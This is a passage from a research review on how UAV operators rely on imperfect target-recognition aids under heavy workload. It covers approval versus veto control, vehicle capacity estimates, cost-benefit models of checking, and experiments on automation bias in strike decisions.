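A threshold that suits an operator with one video feed may not suit the same person with four, because extra work can change how people use an aid. Each added vehicle brings more images to judge, and usually more messages and route changes. In one of the simulations closest to this kind of work, target recognition with four UAVs, busier people followed the aid's advice less. Researchers have mostly expected busy operators to depend more on automation, as people who monitor gauges and automated displays often do.

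### Why more work might change dependence

The simplest reason is lack of time. Chen and colleagues report that switching between tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds, a large part of the 20 seconds allowed for a picture of tanks. They also describe an experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they did not use all the information in front of them.

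An operator may also have time to check the aid but prefer to spend it on another task. Someone who considers the aid good enough might answer a commander's question and leave the aid to recognize the tanks. This can be sensible if the question matters more.

A heavier workload could also raise trust in the aid. An operator who is too busy to check the aid notices fewer of its errors, so it seems to be doing well.

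Depending on which of these explanations applies, the remedy is more time per image, different priorities, or better information about the aid's accuracy. Researchers can't identify the explanation from a dependence score alone, so an experiment needs other measures as well.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Less time to look | Operators look at the raw data too briefly or too late, and a longer deadline restores their checking |
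| Effort moved to other tasks | Operators look less even with time to spare, their other tasks hold up, and new priorities change the pattern |
| Higher trust | Trust ratings rise with load, and the extra dependence outlasts the busy period |

Eye tracking, decision times and a count of unopened images help with the first two rows. None of the experiments below used all of these measures, so the explanations for changes in dependence are mostly guesses.

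### Why reliance can rise while compliance falls

Take the harms assumed earlier: 4 units for overlooking a target, 1 for acting on a false alarm and 0.1 for looking at the raw data. Now suppose that extra work triples the harm from looking, to 0.3, because other tasks are waiting. The operator's best response then changes in some cases:

| Chance that a target is present | Light load | Heavy load |
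|---|---|---|
| 5% | Look | Do nothing |
| 50% | Look | Look |
| 80% | Look | Act without looking |

Looking is worthwhile when the chance of a target is between 2.5% and 90% under light load, but only between 7.5% and 70% under heavy load.

The 5% row could describe either silence from an aid that misses targets or an alert from an aid that often gives false alarms. A busy operator does nothing in either case, which counts as higher reliance after silence but lower compliance after an alert. If alerts are usually right, as in the 80% row, a heavier load should make the operator comply more.

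The eye-tracking experiment by Wickens and colleagues fits the prediction that frequent false alarms make people respond to alerts late or not at all. Under low workload, pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms missed no gauge failures. Under high workload, they missed more than half, while pilots without an aid still missed few. The aided pilots may have ignored alerts on purpose or checked the gauges too late.

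Complying with a gauge alarm usually means interrupting other work. Confirming a red box on a tank takes one click, while studying the tank takes much longer. A busy operator is therefore more tempted to comply when judging tanks than when watching gauges.

### What happens when operators get more vehicles

Ruff and colleagues (2002) had 12 participants control one, two or four simulated UAVs with a decision aid that was either 95% or 100% correct. They compared manual control with two kinds of automation, one that needed the operator's approval and one that acted unless the operator vetoed it. According to Chen and colleagues, participants' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) declined as the number of vehicles increased, most steeply under manual control.

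When the aid was 95% correct, trust fell as the number of UAVs rose, under both approval and veto, which contradicts the idea that load raises trust. Trust did rise with the number of UAVs when the aid was perfect and needed approval.

One possible reason is that people with more vehicles have more chances to see an error. If each UAV produced ten recommendations and the aid was 95% correct, a person would have a 40% chance of receiving at least one wrong recommendation with one UAV and an 87% chance with four. Participants who had to approve recommendations also reported higher workload at 95% reliability than those with a veto, because they noticed that the aid could be wrong and double-checked it, at least while they had few UAVs. But the experiment had many conditions and only 12 participants, and ratings of trust are a poor guide to behaviour.

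The same group got a different result in a 2004 follow-up with two or four UAVs. Participants hardly used the automation in any condition. They used it somewhat more under time pressure, as the usual theory predicts, but still so little that the effect had little practical importance. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, also cite an earlier study in which the choice between two and four UAVs made no significant difference except in combination with other variables.

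Adding a vehicle has a clearer effect when the operator has to fly it. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had 24 pilots fly one or two simulated UAVs to ten command targets while searching the ground and monitoring each aircraft's systems. A second UAV worsened performance on all three tasks. An autopilot reduced that loss, as did presenting some information by sound, which let pilots notice system failures while looking elsewhere.

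Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) then tested 36 licensed pilots with one or two UAVs and again found that an autopilot and automatic alerts helped. This is good evidence that automation can make a second vehicle manageable. But because the automation was reliable, the experiment can't show whether a second vehicle makes people more likely to accept an aid's errors.

Levinthal and Wickens had participants supervise two or four UAVs with an imperfect aid for detecting tanks. One version of the aid was 90% reliable. Two others were 60% reliable: one made three times as many false alarms as misses, and the other did the reverse. People responded more slowly with the false-alarm-prone version than with either of the others.

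Reviewers disagree about what this work shows. Chen and colleagues describe the 2006 paper as support for Meyer's view that false alarms and misses have separate effects, while Dixon and colleagues count the pair's 2005 report as evidence against it. Both summaries compare types of error, but neither compares dependence with two UAVs to dependence with four, which a designer would need here.

### What happens when the same four vehicles bring more tasks

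A cleaner way to study load is to keep the vehicles and target images the same and add other work. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, with 101 students and a version of the four-UAV simulator described at the start. The students judged tanks and counted symbols in images, with an aid that was 80% correct on both jobs. For an hour, they also received side tasks at a low or high rate, for a total of about six or 14 tasks a minute.

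The extra tasks raised students' workload ratings from 46 to 57 out of 100 and lowered their average accuracy from 80.9% to 77.1%. The busier group followed this fairly reliable aid less often when judging tanks, by a moderately large margin (*d* = −0.62), although the researchers had expected it to save effort by following the aid more. On the easier counting task, the extra tasks made almost no difference to how often students followed the aid (*d* = −0.03).

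Following the aid less did not help. Averaged over all groups, students judged 75.7% of the tank images correctly, and they would have done better by confirming every recommendation. They followed the aid 72.9% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, students must have accepted about 80% of its correct recommendations and 43% of its wrong ones, if both scores cover the same images. They corrected more than half of the aid's errors, but the aid made few errors, and they overruled a larger number of correct recommendations.

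Lin and colleagues found that highly conscientious students were especially likely to override the aid under high demand, and suggested that these students were taking charge personally. Hurried guessing is another possible explanation. If students with no time to study the tanks answered more randomly, they would agree with the aid less often without trusting it any less. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by measuring agreement with correct and incorrect recommendations separately. Distrust should lower both rates, while random answers should move both towards 50%.

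Students under high load also left images unopened more than twice as often, although the instructions put the image tasks first. So they depended less on the aid for the images they opened, but more images got no human check. An evaluator who looked only at the clicks would miss the increase in unchecked images, or would misread it as lower dependence if the score counted an unopened image as a rejected recommendation.

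Very light work did not keep dependence steady either. Wohleber et al. gave their 131 students only about two tasks a minute for two hours, with an aid that was 60% or 86.7% correct. On the tank task, students depended on the aid less over time, especially the poorer aid, although Wohleber et al. had expected tired students to rely on it to save effort. With the poorer aid, accuracy also fell after about 45 minutes and recovered only in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over.

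Wohleber et al. suggest that evaluating the aid's advice is a separate task that people drop when they are tired. If so, judging the picture without the aid may feel like less work than comparing their own judgment with its advice. The students could also have learned that the 60% aid was poor, though this explains less of the decline among those with the better aid.

These results conflict with a good deal of earlier work on monitoring. Chen and colleagues cite research from 1993 in which people over-relied on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had one. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with three automated displays, people caught fewer failures under high workload. The aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues were more willing to engage automation when their workload was high.

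The difference may come from what the person has to do. Someone monitoring an automated display relies on it whenever they look away, and load makes people look away. In the tank task, the picture and the advice appear together, and the student has to click on an answer. Once the picture is open, the student can form an opinion at a glance, even if it is a poor one, and following the aid takes no less effort than overruling it. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task under the same load.

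### Approval or veto

The choice between requiring the operator's approval and acting unless the operator vetoes matters more when images are neglected. If ten images expire unopened and the aid is right about eight, a system that requires approval carries out none of the aid's recommendations, while one that acts unless vetoed carries out all ten, including the two wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues compared giving students a veto over the aid with asking for their approval. Students with a veto followed the aid slightly more often (75.6% against 72.8%) and neglected more images. They did not rate their workload significantly lower, although reducing workload is the main reason to use a veto. Ruff and colleagues did not find the expected reduction in their 2004 experiment either. Perceived workload rose with time pressure under veto control but stayed about the same when the automation needed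 approval.

In the 2002 experiment, approval produced the best results overall. Participants destroyed more targets per missile fired, their UAVs suffered less damage, and they had the highest situation awareness. That advantage did not recur in 2004, perhaps because participants used the automation so little.

The best-known result in favour of a veto comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people, most of them air force officers or officers in training, each supervise four UAVs that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. There were four versions of the station, with three people using each:

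| Version | What it did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in tables |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline |
| Active | Also marked busy periods ahead and recommended delaying some targets |
| Super active | Used the timeline, and armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it |

Everyone completed one 30-minute session with seven unexpected changes to the plan and one with 13. Vehicles spent the least time waiting for attention in the veto version. In the busier session, users of the veto version also scored significantly higher than users of the active version (p = .032), but not significantly higher than users of the manual or passive version.

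The active version did worst because its warnings encouraged operators to rearrange the whole schedule. Operators kept requesting delays for distant targets while vehicles needed immediate attention. This version was the closest to approval control, but its recommendations concerned timing, and operators in all three non-veto versions armed and fired by hand. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence against asking operators to approve an aid's judgment about a tank.

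The experiment gives only weak evidence that people with the veto version destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, although the report's summary warns of this and Chen and colleagues cite it as a sign of complacency. There were only eight wrongful strikes, seven of them in the busier sessions, and the four versions did not differ significantly (p = .88). Manual control was also among the worst. The operators who made these strikes had missed or forgotten a message removing the target from the list. The station had no recognition aid that could misidentify a tank.

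The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a veto frees much attention. People with the veto version answered messages about as slowly as those with manual control, and more slowly than those with the passive version. Mitchell and colleagues think people who no longer armed and fired weapons themselves had to work harder to keep track of what was happening.

Requiring approval has its own weakness, because operators can approve an action without checking it. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which pilots short of time often failed to detect conflicts before they approved the automation's actions, especially when it did more than they expected. Approval still seems the safer default for weapons, since an overloaded operator then causes a delay instead of an unreviewed strike. For a routine action such as pointing a camera at a marked vehicle, a mistake does little harm, so a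 veto makes more sense.

### Aids that switch on only under high load

If an aid helps most when operators are busy and tends to make them inattentive the rest of the time, one option is to run it only during busy periods, which researchers call *adaptive automation*. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) tested this in a simulated reconnaissance mission with air and ground vehicles and an imperfect target recognition aid.

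In the first experiment, the person and the aid together did better than either alone, even under high task load. In the second, participants had no aid, one that was always on, or one that switched on when task load was high. Those with the adaptive aid reported lower workload, and more trust and self-confidence, than the other two groups. These are all ratings, so they show that people liked the adaptive aid better, but not that they became better at catching its errors.

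Switching the aid on and off also changes what an unmarked tank means. The lack of a box is some evidence that the tank is not a target, but only while the aid is running. An operator who doesn't notice that the aid is off could still treat a missing box as evidence. This is a realistic worry, because Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of their automation. Displaying the aid's current state may help, but the change comes just as the operator gets busy.

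The system also needs to recognise when the operator's workload is high. Counting tasks is simple but ignores differences between people. Other researchers have used brain activity to detect workload. Lim, Choi and colleagues built a station that responds to the operator's gaze and to the state of the vehicles and mission, described in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*. They compared it with a conventional station in reconnaissance and strike missions with 30 volunteers. A practical advantage of tracking gaze over counting tasks is that it shows whether the operator has looked at an image at all.

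### Estimating a maximum number of vehicles

*Fan-out*, a common estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage, compares how long a vehicle can work unattended with how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each vehicle works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can serve (90 + 30)/30 = 4 vehicles in rotation.

This calculation assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell found in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that including waiting time cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67%. In the example, adding 30 seconds of waiting to each turn would reduce the estimate from 4 vehicles to (90 + 60)/60 = 2.5.

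Faster controls would remove only some of the waiting. In the MIT experiment, 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one came from operators not realising that a vehicle needed attention. This kind of waiting was closely linked to poor performance (r = −.89).

Published limits vary widely with the work involved, as these cases from the review by Chen and colleagues show:

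| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Inspecting sites with two, four or eight ground robots | More inspections with four than with two, but no further gain with eight |
| Finding victims with four, eight or 12 ground robots | Most victims found with eight |
| Selecting targets with four, six or eight UAVs | Slightly worse with more UAVs, and a secondary monitoring task suffered at eight |
| Redirecting missiles in flight | Performance declined above 16 missiles |
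| Authorising weapon release, in a computer model | Operator overloaded at 13 UAVs, even with no other task |

In the target-selection experiment, the number of targets affected people's workload more than the number of UAVs did. Four aircraft over a crowded road may therefore be harder to supervise than eight over open sea. The number of images and messages per minute is a better basis for planning than the number of aircraft.

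The type of vehicle can matter too. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) had 18 people watch for hazards around either a self-driving ground vehicle or a drone. People reported higher workload and lower situation awareness with the drone. The drone scenario had 14 possible hazard positions at three heights, compared with eight on one level for the ground vehicle, so the extra complexity may explain the difference. A vest that vibrated to indicate a hazard's position improved people's ratings of their awareness without raising their workload. Participants supervised one vehicle at a time and had no target recognition aid, so it is still unclear whether such a vest would help someone with four image queues.

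The alternative is to split the vehicles among more people, but those people then have to coordinate, so two operators may be unable to handle twice as many vehicles as one. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation of several remotely piloted aircraft to examine the added work of coordination.

Fan-out has a more serious problem for a station with a target recognition aid, because careless checking raises the capacity it predicts. An operator who confirms every red box in one second needs little time per vehicle, so the formula gives that person a higher capacity than someone who studies each tank for ten seconds. A designer should therefore first decide how many of the aid's errors the operator must catch, then add vehicles and tasks only as long as the operator still meets that standard.

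## How operators check a recommendation

An operator who checks a mark has less time for other images and messages. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, how likely the mark is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the PPV, the probability that a marked object is a target. Let *M* be the harm from ignoring a real target, *F* the harm from acting on a false one, and *C* the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Accepting the mark without looking loses (1 − *p*)*F* on average, ignoring it loses *pM*, and checking it loses *C*. Checking is therefore the best choice when:

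*C* < min(*pM*, (1 − *p*)*F*)

This holds when *p* is between *C*/*M* and 1 − *C*/*F*. Schuler derives the same limits from the gains and losses of each outcome. Suppose that both errors do 10 units of harm and a check costs 2:

| PPV | Loss if accepted | Loss if ignored | Loss if checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | Ignore |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Check |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | Accept |

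At a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, the operator can guess correctly nine times out of ten, so a check would change the decision only one time in ten. If a check lost the operator more than 5 units, it would never be worthwhile, because even at a PPV of 0.5 a guess loses only 5 units on average.

With the harms assumed earlier for a strike (1 unit for a check, 50 for a miss and 1,000 for hitting the wrong object), checking is best at any PPV between 0.02 and 0.999. Even if 99% of marks are correct, accepting one without checking causes 10 units of harm on average, ten times the harm of a check. But if a false mark only points a camera at the wrong truck, causing 5 units of harm, the operator should accept marks without checking once the PPV exceeds 0.8.

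In practice, a check doesn't always reveal the truth. Suppose that after studying the picture the operator still confirms 5% of false marks and rejects 10% of real targets. At a PPV of 0.9, the loss from the strike decision is 10.5 units if the operator checks the mark, 45 if the operator ignores it and 100 if the operator accepts it without checking. Checking is still clearly the best option, and it remains the best up to a PPV of about 0.994. An operator who looks at every picture but then confirms every mark spends effort on checking without preventing any errors.

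### When there is not enough time

If four vehicles each raise 1.5 alerts a minute and each check takes 12 seconds, checking each minute's six alerts would take 72 seconds. An operator who did nothing else could check five of them. One who spent 20 seconds a minute on messages and routes could check only about three, and being told to be more careful wouldn't give that operator time to check the rest.

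Operators can also fall behind when the total work fits into a minute, because alerts do not arrive at even intervals. At four alerts a minute, checking takes 48 seconds, or 80% of the operator's time. If alerts arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

wait = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

Here *s* is the length of a check and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time spent checking. The average wait is 0.8 × 12 / (2 × 0.2) = 24 seconds, longer than the 20 seconds that Wohleber et al. allowed for an image. The formula assumes that images wait as long as necessary, but with a deadline many would expire instead. At 2.5 alerts a minute, checking takes half of the operator's time and the average wait falls to 6 seconds. A designer who wants every mark checked should therefore leave much of the operator's time free.

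If some marks must go unchecked, the operator should spend time on the checks that prevent the most harm. If the harms of a strike are the same as before and a check reveals the truth, checking reduces expected harm by 24 units at a PPV of 0.5, 46.5 at 0.95 and 9 at 0.99, compared with the better of accepting and ignoring. The reduction is largest near 0.95, where accepting and ignoring are about equally harmful. To use this, the operator would have to know how the PPV differs between kinds of marks or terrain.

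### What people do when they can check

Manzey and colleagues varied how demanding checking was across the four chemical plant experiments introduced earlier. In the third, participants had to inspect two readings, which took about 14 seconds instead of the eight needed in the second. In the fourth, they had the shorter check but also had to exchange coolant between tanks. The table shows the most common responses to an alarm.

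| Experiment | Participants | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.3 and 0.5 | PPV 0.7 | PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raw data | 56 | Ignore | Mixed | Accept | Accept |
| 8-second check | 80 | Check | Check | Check | Accept |
| 14-second check | 60 | Check | Check | Check | Accept or check |
| 8-second check, extra task | 60 | Ignore | Check | Accept | Accept |

Without raw data, operators make the most correct decisions by accepting every alarm if the PPV is above 0.5 and ignoring every alarm if it is below. Many participants instead accepted some alarms and ignored others, although they could not tell which were true. Mixing responses in this way lowers accuracy. If 70% of alarms are correct, someone who accepts all of them is right 70% of the time, while someone who accepts a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time.

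A rough estimate from the payment scheme is that checking an alarm in the second experiment was worthwhile when the PPV was between about 0.25 and 0.75. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, a difference of four. Each chemical order earned 1.5 points and took about ten seconds when people did little checking, so people gave up roughly one point by spending eight seconds on a check.

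Participants mostly behaved as this estimate predicts at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.9, but not at 0.1, where they checked nearly every alarm although they would have earned more by ignoring them. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, they completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. But their decisions after an alarm were 98% correct at a PPV of 0.1 and only 82% correct at 0.7, because they checked more of the alarms at 0.1.

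Participants lost about two points by making the 14-second check, the most any check could save, so it was hardly ever worthwhile. It was still the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people feel worse about wrongly ignoring an alarm than wrongly obeying one. The story about a chemical plant may have strengthened that feeling.

Adding an extra task had a larger effect than lengthening the check. With the extra task, participants ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and accepted most at 0.7. The greater burden of checking explains both changes. Manzey and colleagues interpret them as greater trust in the alarm system, which would not explain why people ignored more alarms. It is less clear why nearly doubling the length of a check had so little effect. Perhaps people notice a neglected task more easily than a few lost seconds. The comparison is between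 different groups, with only 12 people at each PPV in the last two experiments.

The busier participants also checked fewer green lights. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9%, compared with about 40% in the second experiment. The lower rate was closer to the best strategy for earning points, since checking such a light saved only about 0.28 points on average. The same change could be dangerous in a search for real targets, where a miss could do far more harm.

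### How close people come to the best strategy

In the 22 studies that Schuler combined, the share of alerts that people accepted without checking rose by about seven percentage points for every ten-point rise in PPV. When the aid was silent, the share accepted without checking rose by about nine points for every ten-point rise in NPV. The fitted lines for blind acceptance and checking crossed near a PPV of 70% for alerts and an NPV of 60% for silence. Schuler interprets these as the points where people switch from checking the aid to trusting it.

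Designers should not use those crossing points as limits. Only three of the articles measured how often people checked alerts, and only two measured how often they checked when the aid was silent. The best point to switch also depends on what people lose by checking or not checking, which differed between studies. Schuler notes that 70% is close to the reliability at which Wickens and Dixon found that aids begin to help, and concludes that people check appropriately. But the 70% is a PPV and Wickens and Dixon's figure is an overall reliability, so the match may be a coincidence.

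Schuler's own experiment allows a more direct comparison with the best strategy. Each of the 125 participants completed 100 ten-second trials of a simulated drone surveillance mission. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross, for up to ten points a trial, while an aid announced whether a threat was present. They could switch to a second display, where four images always showed whether there was a threat, but they couldn't see the tracking task while looking at it. A correct decision about the threat earned up to five points and a wrong one earned none.

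Tracking scores averaged 3.97 points lower in trials with a check. A blind guess loses at most 2.5 points on average (half of five), so checking was never worthwhile on these figures. The best strategy was to accept all alerts if the positive predictive value (PPV) was above 0.5 and ignore them all if it was below.

| PPV | Best response | Checked, first 25 trials | Checked, last 25 trials | Accepted unchecked, last 25 | Ignored unchecked, last 25 |
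|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Ignore | 66% | 59% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.33 | Ignore | 63% | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| 0.46 | Ignore | 85% | 65% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.57 | Accept | 65% | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 0.67 | Accept | 65% | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Participants in four of the five groups moved slowly towards the best strategy. The fifth group, with a PPV of 0.46, increasingly accepted alerts without checking. This mistake lost them few points, because accepting and ignoring alerts are almost equally good at that PPV. Participants also kept checking when there was no alert. With an NPV of 0.96, they still checked a third of these trials at the end, although each check gained them only about 0.2 points on average.

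The figure of 3.97 points may be too high. It compares trials with and without a check, so if people who were worse at tracking checked more often, some of the difference reflects their skill. If a check actually lowered the score by two points, checking would be worthwhile at PPVs between 0.4 and 0.6, and the two middle groups would have had good reason to check. The group with a PPV of 0.18 would still have checked far too much, since each check could save it only 0.9 points on average.

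In both experiments, people who had time to check tended to check more than was best for their score. This is reassuring for strikes, where an error does far more harm than losing a few points, but less so for an operator with 72 seconds of checking to do each minute, because every unnecessary check takes time from a necessary one. Participants could also count on finding the right answer in the raw data, which an operator studying a distant tank cannot do.

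### Where people look

A log of clicks can show whether an operator opened an image, but not which parts of it the operator examined. Lu and Sarter used eye tracking to study this in a UAV simulation. The aid's marks appeared in the same part of the screen as the images, so it was hard to tell whether someone looking there was using the aid or searching without it.

In *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, Rogers and Khasawneh (2019) put the aid's cues in a separate part of the display. Thirty students searched for red dots on the ground during 20-minute missions with two or four UAVs. The published results cover the missions with four. The aid found 90% of targets for one group and 50% for the other. Students with the poorer aid looked at the UAV images for longer in total, which was appropriate because they had to find half of the targets themselves.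 They also trusted the aid less and tagged targets less well.

The experiment can't show how much of the extra looking came from experience with the aid's misses, because Rogers and Khasawneh told the group with the poorer aid that its UAVs had old or worn-out sensors, and the other group that its sensors were new. The warning alone could have made students search more. A red dot is much easier to recognise than an enemy tank, so time spent looking at the images was probably a better sign of effective checking than it would be in a real search.

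### Cues that end the search too early

A box shows operators where to look, but may also discourage them from looking elsewhere. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite work by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull on this danger. People who rely too heavily on a cue may overlook targets they did not expect. They may also stop searching once they have found the marked target, an effect researchers call *satisfaction of search*, or assume that the aid has marked every target.

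Stopping a search early matters most when pictures contain several targets. Suppose each picture has two targets and an aid finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the other. It will mark both in 81% of pictures, only one in 18% and neither in 1%. Nine out of ten missed targets will therefore be in pictures where the aid correctly marked the other target. An operator who searches carefully only when a picture has no boxes would find at most a tenth of the targets the aid missed.

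Which objects the aid marks may also affect how carefully people search. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which people screening luggage detected threats more accurately when the aid's false alarms marked objects that looked clearly different from the threats. Such obvious errors may remind people to keep searching. Designers still shouldn't add them deliberately, because false alarms take time and can weaken compliance.

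Smith and colleagues studied what happens when operators are tired. They analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel, trained to find threats on the seabed, who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images like those that uncrewed vehicles collect. They did one session without an aid while alert, then three with an aid as they became more tired. The aid highlighted possible targets but made both false alarms and misses. Its behaviour did not change between sessions.

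The operators' detection accuracy with the aid stayed stable as they became more tired, but their trust in the aid fell and their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. An operator who is short of time will probably recheck the images that seem most doubtful. If confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the operator will recheck the wrong images. In seabed searches, the navy also uses confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or destroy a possible threat.

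Nobody in the experiment worked without the aid while tired, so the results don't show that the aid protected people from fatigue. Participants might have stayed accurate without it, especially with practice. Their trust may have fallen because they had used an imperfect aid for longer rather than because they were tired.

### Looking without seeing

An operator may confirm the aid's box on a friendly tank without opening the picture, or after opening it and looking at something else. Some operators will look straight at the tank but be unable to tell whose it is. Others may recognise it as friendly but decide that the aid is more likely to be right.

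Time spent looking at the raw data is a poor measure of how well someone checks. When busy, the pilots with the miss-prone alert caught fewer gauge failures than unaided pilots, despite their extra time looking at the raw data. The students in Lin and colleagues' study also appear to have accepted many wrong recommendations after opening the tank images. Some probably couldn't tell the tanks apart, while others may have seen the difference and followed the aid anyway.

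These failures need different remedies. More time would help an operator who never opens the picture, but one who can't recognise the tank in it needs a better image, another sensor or more training. An evaluator can identify the second problem by having the same operator judge the images without the aid, and can then add deliberate errors to the aid's marks to measure how many the operator accepts. To find out whether operators abandon correct judgments, the evaluator has to record their judgments before they see the advice.

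### Advice that comes after a first judgment

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simplified drone mission that recorded participants' first judgments before a robot responded to them. Each trial showed eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

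| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers, so the loss of accuracy came from the half of trials when it disagreed. They also reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 61.9% and 66.7% of disagreements. A robot with a human-like face and gestures had little more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

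Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, even though the robot had said that it could be wrong. But participants could not check its advice, because the symbol was gone and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been correct. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. When two independent opinions conflict and both answers are equally common, the more accurate source is more likely to be right. Anyone who believed that the robot was right 80% of the time should therefore have followed it in every disagreement. Participants in the second experiment did rate it as better at the task than themselves, so their mistake may have been overrating the robot rather than acting on that rating.

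They also had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing, because 12 trials were too few to reliably tell it apart from an 80% accurate robot. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with the accurate robot on about 4.4 of the 12 trials if their errors were independent, and the random robot disagreed on six.

When the robot disagreed, participants were less likely to change an answer if it was correct or if they were more confident in it. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The experiments are good evidence that people will give up an uncertain judgment when a machine disagrees, even in a decision about killing, but weak evidence about trained operators who can inspect an image. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military target identification.

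They suggest making people think before they receive advice, or showing advice only on request, because similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own results cast doubt on the first idea, since every participant had already given an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, and most still reversed their answers when it disagreed.

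Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) also tested advice given after a first judgment. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, using a picture that people could identify for themselves in at least some rounds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

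Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

In the original survey, people were more likely to change their answer if the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Overreliance also varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. A short introduction to AI may therefore not be enough to make someone use it carefully.

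The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the matched civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer after advice from a well-tested source as after advice from one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better judges of when to follow advice.

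Skill at the task could explain much of the difference in how often the cadets and civilians switched. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had little to lose by following advice. The groups also took part in different years, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets' response to testing is better evidence of good judgment, because the cadets who received each version of the description had the same training.

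People in Kahn and colleagues' task seem to have followed contrary advice less often than those in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, but the published rates can't be compared directly. Kahn and colleagues count switches across all advice, including advice that agreed with the first answer. The advice was right half the time at random, so about half of it should have contradicted that answer. A summary table gives switching rates of 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, which would mean that they switched in about 46% and 28% of disagreements. The text of the paper gives rates about half as high. Both sets of rates are lower than the 58% and 67% for Holbrook and colleagues' random robot, perhaps because people in Kahn and colleagues' task could see more of the evidence for themselves.

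Asking operators to judge each image before they see the aid's answer preserves a record of their unaided judgment, but it loses most of the time the aid would have saved. At six images a minute and 12 seconds each, the operator again has 72 seconds of work every minute. A designer could reserve this procedure for marks that may lead to a strike and show the aid's answer first for everything else.

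## How operators learn an aid's error rate

To decide which marks to check, operators need a rough idea of how often the aid is wrong. They can learn this from experience or be told a figure. People learn slowly from experience even when they see the right answer every time, and operators in the field often never see it. Being told a figure is faster, but some figures are misleading, and one that is accurate over desert may be badly wrong over snow.

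### Learning with immediate feedback

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) studied how well people track changes in an aid's reliability. Students sorted ships on a chart into six types. For each ship, they gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning the right answer, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The same researchers used this task in a related experiment published in 2023.

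| Experiment | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|
| 2022, constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| 2022, shifting | 95% and 55% in turn, changing every 40 ships (one group began at 95%, another at 55%) |
| 2022, temporary drop | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| 2023 | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |

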